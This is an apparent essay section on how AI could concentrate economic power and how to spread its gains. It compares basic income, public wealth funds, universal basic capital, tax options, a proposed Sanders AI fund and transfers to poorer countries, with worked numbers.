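Suppose one company's AI is 80 percent as capable as the leader's. If both AIs double in capability every year, the follower stays at 80 percent. But if better AI also speeds up AI research, the leader grows faster because it is ahead. Say the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 80, and each grows every year by a percentage equal to its current level. The follower then falls to 72 percent of the leader's level after one year, 59 percent after two and 38 percent after three.

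*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI does as much research as people, the amount of research AI does could grow at least 25-fold a year. A lab four months ahead would then have AI doing almost three times as much research as its rival's. This lead would matter most if each discovery made the next one easier. If discoveries got harder, the leader would reach the harder ones first and the others could catch up.

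Followers can also copy. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, partly because researchers publish their methods and move between companies. Superhuman AI could weaken both channels. A lab whose AI does its research employs fewer people for rivals to hire, and the AI has no career to advance by publishing. Followers could still learn from spies and leaks, and would still benefit from knowing that something is possible. The spread of chip ownership would help them more, since a discovery is worth little without chips to run it on, and no single AI developer controls most of them.

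Companies can also merge instead of outgrowing one another. A lab that can't afford its next model may sell itself to one that can. Antitrust law is meant to prevent mergers that leave too few competitors, but enforcing it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies in September 2025. If technology moved ten times as fast, those five years would bring as much change as fifty do now. Blocking a merger is quicker than breaking up a company afterwards, so competition authorities would have to act while a merger still looked harmless.

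Easier bargaining could also bring owners together. If their agents could negotiate and enforce a treaty covering every company and government, its members might be safer from arms races and new weapons. A treaty strong enough to do that would be close to Bostrom's singleton, even if thousands of owners had signed it. Whether such a treaty was good or bad would depend on who had a vote and whether members could leave.

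Governments have tried to centralize a dangerous technology before. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Rivalry prevented a single owner, but governments did limit how far nuclear weapons spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. AI would be harder to contain because models, unlike bombs, can be copied, although large numbers of advanced chips are almost as hard to hide as a uranium plant.

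Rivalry between the United States and China could have the same double effect on AI. Neither wants the other to become the single dominant owner, so each has good reason to stay close behind if it can't lead. But each also has reason to bring its own companies together, keep its best models secret and limit what its allies may use. The review of new models before release is a mild step in that direction.

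*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and the parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It argues that agreements to share power have to come early, because whoever is ahead later will have little reason to sign. Chip factories take years to build, so how many countries could hold out against a leader in the 2030s depends a good deal on what they start building now. If only the United States and China could, the world would still be multipolar, but everyone else would use AI on terms set by one of the two.

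## Ways to share income and control

Having many owners of AI doesn't by itself give any income to people who own nothing. Trammell and Ho order proposals for providing that income by how much control over productive assets each would give citizens. The proposals range from voluntary donations by owners to a system in which every citizen owns machines and can switch them off.

### From gifts to off switches

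The table fits two more proposals, free basic services and shared compute, into their scale.

| | Who pays | Who decides | If the government changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners, by choice | The owners | Little changes, but owners can stop at any time |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | The legislature | Payments shrink or stop |
| Free basic services | Taxpayers | Officials | Queues grow and quality falls |
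| State-owned fund | Whoever gives up the shares or oil money | The fund's board | It can spend the fund or cut the payout |
| Universal basic capital | Existing shareholders or taxpayers | Each citizen, as a shareholder | It has to seize private property |
| Shared compute | Owners of data centers, or taxpayers | Each citizen, as a user or landlord | It can leave new chips out of the scheme |
| Capital with an off switch | As for basic capital | Each citizen | It has to get past the switches |

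Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024. Split equally among all Americans, that would be roughly $1,700 each, but most donors have other causes in mind.

A basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. A government can erode it by not raising it as the economy grows. A payment that starts at 10 percent of average income and is never raised falls to about 2.5 percent of average income after ten years if the economy grows by 15 percent a year. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) therefore recommend tying the payment to income from capital, though they expect the owners of capital to lobby against this.

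Free basic services would work like the Norwegian or Swedish welfare state with food and housing added. They have an advantage over cash where supply is tight. If a city has too few homes and everyone gets another $10,000, much of the money goes to landlords, whereas building free flats adds homes. The drawback is that an official chooses which flat each person gets. Free services could also become much cheaper to provide if AI taught students and diagnosed patients.

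Unlike a basic income, a state-owned fund gives the public a shareholder's vote, in addition to the state's power to pass laws, and dividends that continue if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives these votes and dividends directly to citizens. This doesn't always give them more control in practice, because 340 million people with a few shares each would struggle to agree on how to vote, while a fund can vote as a block.

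Trammell and Ho offer three reasons to give people ownership stakes instead of cash they could use to buy shares. People may save too little because they grew up in a world where they could always earn a living. A large fund can also invest in private companies that won't deal with small investors. Finally, widely spread ownership may protect people other than the owner, much as the American Founders thought that an armed population protected even the unarmed from oppression.

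Two historical schemes show how basic capital can succeed or fail. Britain gave children born between September 2002 and January 2011 usually £250 or more in an account locked until age 18. A new government stopped the payments for later babies, but children who already had accounts kept them. Hundreds of thousands of them turned 18 without claiming the money. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers at once for very little, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues say that people should not be able to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because otherwise it would soon stop reducing inequality.

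Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. The slice would have to be a share of whatever computing power exists at the time, because particular chips lose value. If hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, which Albrecht considers plausible, $1,000 worth of chips would be worth about $170 after five years.

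### What each person would get

The United States has a GDP of roughly $30 trillion and about 340 million people. If the government raised an extra 10 percent of GDP in tax, or about $3 trillion a year, and divided it equally, each person would get about $8,800 a year.

The table repeats the calculation for the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled, in which the economy in 2030 is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI. The last column assumes ten more years of growth at that scenario's rate of 15.4 percent a year. The table holds population and prices constant.

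| Extra tax, as a share of GDP | GDP of $30 trillion | Extreme scenario, $40 trillion | Ten years later, $166 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4,400 | $5,800 | $24,500 |
| 10% | $8,800 | $11,700 | $48,900 |
| 25% | $22,100 | $29,200 | $122,300 |

A payment of $8,800 is a little over half the official US poverty line for someone who lives alone, but a family of four would get about $35,000, slightly above the line for a family that size. Raising the money would take American taxes from about a quarter of GDP to about 35 percent, near the average for rich countries. So a modest basic income is affordable now, though only with much higher taxes. People would get much of that money back. With a flat 10 percent tax on all income, someone on $20,000 would gain $6,800, someone on $88,000 would come out about even, and someone on $500,000 would lose $41,000.

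The middle column is discouraging because an analyst who loses a $90,000 job in the extreme scenario gets only $11,700. Yet compensating the cognitive workers who lose out in that scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP, slightly less than the universal payment costs. A universal payment is simple, and people are unlikely to lose it by accident, but most of the money goes to people who still have their jobs. It replaces wages generously only after years of very fast growth, and the people who lose their jobs first have to get through those years.

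### Alaska, cash trials and the welfare state

Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund it built with oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of similar states. They found no fall in employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some Alaskans probably worked less because of the dividend, while their neighbors' spending created jobs for others.

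The dividend has been less secure than the fund. Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the fund's principal, but in 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The dividend is popular and has lasted more than forty years, but with the budget tight, it fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

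Larger payments have somewhat larger effects on work. In a US trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group got $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have or be seeking a job. A German trial that paid €1,200 a month found no reduction in hours. Growiec and colleagues conclude from such research that basic income generally does little to discourage work and makes people feel better and more secure.

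A small fall in working hours would hardly be a problem in an economy that needs fewer workers. The trials can't show how people would live if nearly everyone depended on the payment, because participants knew the money would stop and most of their landlords, employers and neighbors weren't getting it. No country has yet introduced a permanent basic income.

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing American think tank People's Policy Project, argues that welfare states already have the tools to support people who lose work to AI. Only about 163 million of the 340 million Americans have jobs. The others are mostly children, pensioners, students, carers, and people who are ill or looking for work, and every rich country has programs that pay at least some of them. If AI put more people out of work, a government could raise unemployment benefits, lower the pension age and increase child allowances.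 To share ownership, Bruenig proposed in 2018 that the United States build up a public fund and give each adult one share, which would pay a dividend but could not be sold.

This argument is strong on practical grounds because the agencies already exist, know where people live, and could send larger payments next month. But many of the programs assume that work is available. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks and require people to look for a job, which makes little sense if there are far fewer jobs than people. Many of the programs are also funded by payroll taxes, so they would lose revenue just as more people claimed. A government would have to rewrite the conditions and find other funding, which is the harder task.

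### What to tax when wages shrink

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes while AI is replacing workers. These taxes collect money from owners when they spend, without discouraging saving. For example, someone with $100 can spend it now or invest it at 5 percent and spend $105 next year. If a tax raises all prices by 20 percent, the money buys $83 worth of goods now or $87.50 worth next year, which is still 5 percent more. A 20 percent tax on investment income would reduce the gain from waiting to 4 percent.

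A consumption tax falls most heavily on people who spend everything they earn, so a government would have to return much of the money to them. It would also collect very little from the frugal family in the section on ownership, which saved 90 percent of its income, even as the family's fortune grew. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fail for a similar reason once AI systems use a large share of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. At that point governments would have to tax AI and its capital directly.

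Taxes on capital are the hardest for one country to collect on its own. If investors insist on 6 percent after tax and a country takes 40 percent of capital income, a data center there has to earn 10 percent, compared with 6 percent in a neighboring country without the tax. Companies will build in the neighboring country instead, and the first country loses both the revenue and the investment. If both countries levy the same tax, companies gain nothing by moving, but each government can then attract investment by quietly charging a little less.

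Countries have tried to stop this. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits everywhere. In January 2026, under American pressure, they exempted US-based companies, which include most of the leading AI companies, from the agreement's main enforcement rules. A much higher tax on the owners of superhuman AI would need a stronger agreement than the one governments have just weakened.

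Governments can avoid part of the problem by taxing rents, which are income beyond what investors needed to make the investment. If an investor would have built a chip factory for a 6 percent return and earns 25 percent, a tax on the difference shouldn't stop investors from building the next one. But rents are hard to identify after a risky investment has succeeded. If nine AI companies in ten fail, the tenth company's backers invested only because they hoped for an enormous return, and a tax official who looks only at the company that survived will mistake most of its profit for rent.

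Land is the standard example of a good thing to tax, because nobody can move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. For now, though, natural resources earn only around 5 percent of income, so even a 100 percent tax on those earnings would raise no more than the amount in the first row of the payment table. Growiec and colleagues also consider taxing electricity, which AI needs and meters already measure, though data centers can move to wherever electricity is cheapest.

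Inheritance taxes raise even less at present. The US estate tax brings in roughly 0.1 percent of GDP, or about $90 per American. Higher rates and fewer loopholes would help, but when returns are very high, a tax collected once per generation does little to stop fortunes from growing. If the frugal family's heirs paid 40 percent of their $143 million, and the rest kept growing at 18 percent a year as before, they would recover the loss in about three years.

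*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes a surcharge on paid use of AI models. Because the tax applies at the point of sale, a company couldn't escape it by moving its headquarters. For now it would raise very little. At Anthropic's August 2026 sales rate of $65 billion a year, a 10 percent tax on all its revenue would come to about $19 per American per year. Large customers could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

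All of these taxes can pay for transfers, but most don't change a company's incentive to replace its workers. In the hundred-firm example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm saves $3 million by automating and costs the others $9.9 million in lost sales. A 30 percent tax on profits reduces the saving to $2.1 million, so the firm still automates. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that only a tax on automation itself fully corrects this incentive. If each firm that automated had to pay $9.9 million, it would automate only when its saving was larger than the damage to the others. But a foreign competitor wouldn't pay the tax, and no tax office knows how large the damage is.

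### Two attempts to rank the options

Google DeepMind has published two comparisons of policies, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. One, by Jacobs and Imas (2026), judges eleven policies by whether they protect people's welfare, whether they give people agency and democratic power, how well they hold up in different futures, and how feasible they are. The other, a research paper, uses automated agents to assess 24 policies in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labor. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

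A negative income tax pays people when their income is low and taxes them when it is high. A simple version might guarantee each adult $12,000 and reduce the payment by 40 cents for every dollar earned, so it reaches zero at $30,000 of earnings. A bookkeeper who earns $50,000 gets nothing. If AI cuts her earnings to $10,000, she gets $8,000 without waiting for a new law, and if she loses her job, she gets the full $12,000.

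The policy is labeled "least regret" because it suits either outcome. If AI is an ordinary technology, the policy costs little more than existing welfare. If wages vanish, it becomes a basic income for everyone without capital. Dynan and colleagues likewise think policies that work across different scenarios would be especially valuable, since nobody knows which scenario is coming.

The recommendation would be more convincing if people, rather than automated agents, had done the assessment. Automated agents are likely to repeat common opinions in economics, where the negative income tax has had supporters since Milton Friedman promoted it in 1962. The policy also does nothing about ownership. Its cost would peak when revenue from wage taxes had disappeared. Guaranteeing $12,000 to all 260 million US adults would cost about 10 percent of today's GDP.

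Growiec and colleagues reach a different answer by asking which part of the economy will be scarce. Production needs physical capital, including chips and robots, as well as mental work, which either people or AI can do. As long as people have to do some of it, their share of income holds up. When AI can do all of the mental work, software can be copied onto every available chip, so mental work becomes abundant and physical capital becomes the scarce input. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of that capital.

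It follows that a tax on AI software is the least effective of the policies they consider. It may reduce inequality at first, but the software's share of income shrinks toward zero and the revenue goes with it. A tax on capital keeps working. If all income comes from capital, and the government taxes it at rate τ and shares the money equally, then

inequality after tax = (1 − τ)² × inequality before tax

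where inequality is the variance of incomes relative to the average. With an average income of $100,000 and a 40 percent tax, a family with $500,000 from capital ends up with $340,000, and a family with no capital gets $40,000. The gap between them falls from $500,000 to $300,000, and the variance falls to 36 percent of what it was.

If citizens held equal shares in 40 percent of all capital, universal basic capital could give both families the same incomes as the tax. It would also be harder to undo or evade. A new government can cut the tax to 10 percent with a single vote, and an accountant can hide taxable income, but shares that already belong to someone else are harder to take or conceal. Growiec and colleagues therefore think the policies most likely to reduce inequality for good are a basic income funded by capital taxes and universal basic capital, which is the only one of their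 policies that changes who owns things.

Their ranking depends on AI software becoming cheap, which fits the fall in token prices and the large profits of chipmakers. But if one lab kept a large lead and charged high prices, its software would earn a lot for a long time, and a tax on its sales would be worth having. Governments don't need to know in advance which will happen. They could start with a broad tax on profits, which would apply whether the profits go to the owners of software or of chips.

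### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would make the public a half-owner of large AI companies. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50 percent tax, in shares, to a sovereign wealth fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), a seven-member board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate would run the fund. The fund couldn't sell its shares or bail out AI companies. Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the shares' average value on dividends and on needs such as housing and health care.

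Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion (Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per American, which matches Sanders's estimate of roughly $1,000 each. Since the fund can't sell its shares, this money has to come from dividends. Private shareholders own the other half of the companies, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Anthropic, one of the largest, expected an operating profit of $559 million in its best quarter so far, and Sanders acknowledges that many of the companies make no profit at present. The public would therefore receive very little from its large shareholding for some years.

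The idea has support well beyond the left. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss government stakes, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would put substantial money behind a policy framework for job displacement. He thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. He mentions universal capital accounts and a basic income funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Jason Stockwood, then Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country might need some sort of basic income, along with retraining, as AI eliminates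 jobs, though this was not government policy.

Critics doubt that the comparison with existing funds holds. Cameron thinks Silicon Valley companies are too different from the industries that usually finance such funds. Oil stays under a country's territory whoever pumps it, for example, while engineers can leave and start a company abroad. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman cites economists on the left and right who warn that Norway had a surplus to invest, whereas the United States would be borrowing. That is a good objection to buying shares, but Sanders would take them as a tax. The problem with his plan is that investors who have lost half of one company to the state will want a better return before they back the next, because they can't be sure the tax will happen only once.

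Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have major control of the companies and a reason to never let them fail. Zuckerman similarly suspects that a fund would protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The bill's ban on bailouts helps only a little, since a government can also protect a company with contracts or lenient rules. If a new safety law reduced the value of AI companies by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion and each citizen's dividend would fall by about $100. Voters would notice the smaller dividend more easily than an accident the law prevented.

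Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Sanders cares about control at least as much as money, and wants the public to be able to reject decisions that would destroy large numbers of jobs.

That control is also the bill's greatest danger. The same fund would own half of several rival companies, and the president would pick its board. A president with a loyal Senate could come close to being the single dominant owner that having many AI companies is supposed to prevent. Norway's fund avoids this by keeping its stakes small. It may not hold more than 10 percent of any company's voting shares, yet it manages well over $2 trillion, according to Zuckerman. An American fund could take non-voting shares, or Congress could split the shares among several funds with separately elected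 boards. Either option would give up some of the power to veto company decisions, but would make that power harder to abuse.

### Sharing ownership before the gains arrive

Many supporters of basic capital want to hand out shares early, partly because it could be easier politically. If AI raises the value of a $1,000 share to $20,000, a government that waited has to take $20,000 instead of $1,000 from an investor, who by then thinks of that money as their own and has more to resist with. Workers today also have bargaining power that they might later lose.

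Early ownership also works as insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood point out. If AI takes an accountant's job, her shares in AI companies should be worth far more. If AI disappoints, the shares are worth little but she keeps her salary. Her wages can't protect her this way, and neither can a house in a town full of accountants, because its price would probably fall as they lost work.

Buying shares early saves a government less than it might seem, because today's prices already include the gains that investors expect. Buying early saves money only if AI does better than they expect, or if owners give up their shares for less than full payment.

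Early stakes also have to be large. To live on $40,000 a year from investments that pay 5 percent, a person needs $800,000. Even if shares rise 20-fold, everyone would have to start with $40,000 in shares, which comes to $13.6 trillion for 340 million people. If Sanders is right that a half stake in AI companies would be worth $7 trillion, that is nearly their entire value. So early ownership can supplement other income, but it can replace wages only if AI companies grow far more than 20-fold or the scheme includes much more of the economy.

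The United States has started to spread share ownership in a small way. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 through 2028 and invests it in American shares. At a return of 7 percent a year, the account holds about $3,400 when the child turns 18. At the 20 percent that an automated economy might offer, it holds about $27,000. People born before 2025 don't get the $1,000, including everyone whose job is now at risk.

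### People in other countries

None of these schemes pays anything to a call center worker in Manila whose American client has switched to AI. Money from a national fund or basic income goes to a country's own citizens, and the countries with the most valuable AI companies have only a small share of the world's population.

Preventing the worst poverty would take a small share of the world's yearly output. One percent of that output is about $1.2 trillion. Divided among the poorest billion people, it would give each of them $1,200 a year, more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. A dollar also usually buys more in poor countries. Rich countries gave about $210 billion in foreign aid in 2024, less than a fifth of the $1.2 trillion.

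Delivering the money is no longer the main obstacle either. In a trial in rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households by mobile phone. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that the local economy grew by about $2.50 for every dollar sent, and that prices barely rose. Critics often expect cash on this scale to drive up prices, and it might in places where goods can't arrive easily.

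Rich countries lack a reason to pay for transfers to poorer ones. Citizens can vote for a share of their own country's income, but Kenyans can't vote in US elections. A dependable system of international transfers would need a treaty, or an international fund that owned shares itself and so didn't rely on yearly contributions. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within a country may even fall when foreigners own its AI and machines, because the profits go abroad, but this leaves the country poorer.

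Poorer countries could try to collect some of the money themselves. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal that would base each company's contribution to a national capital fund on its sales in that country, wherever the company was headquartered. If Kenya accounted for 1 percent of an AI company's sales, it could claim a contribution on 1 percent of the company. But it might not be able to collect. Canada dropped its tax on the local revenue of large technology companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

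A government can buy foreign shares without anyone's permission. If it invested $100 per citizen in the world's stock markets and earned 20 percent a year, each citizen's stake would be worth about $3,800 after twenty years. But the poorest governments spend less than $100 per citizen on health over several years, and they would be relying on a forecast of high returns.
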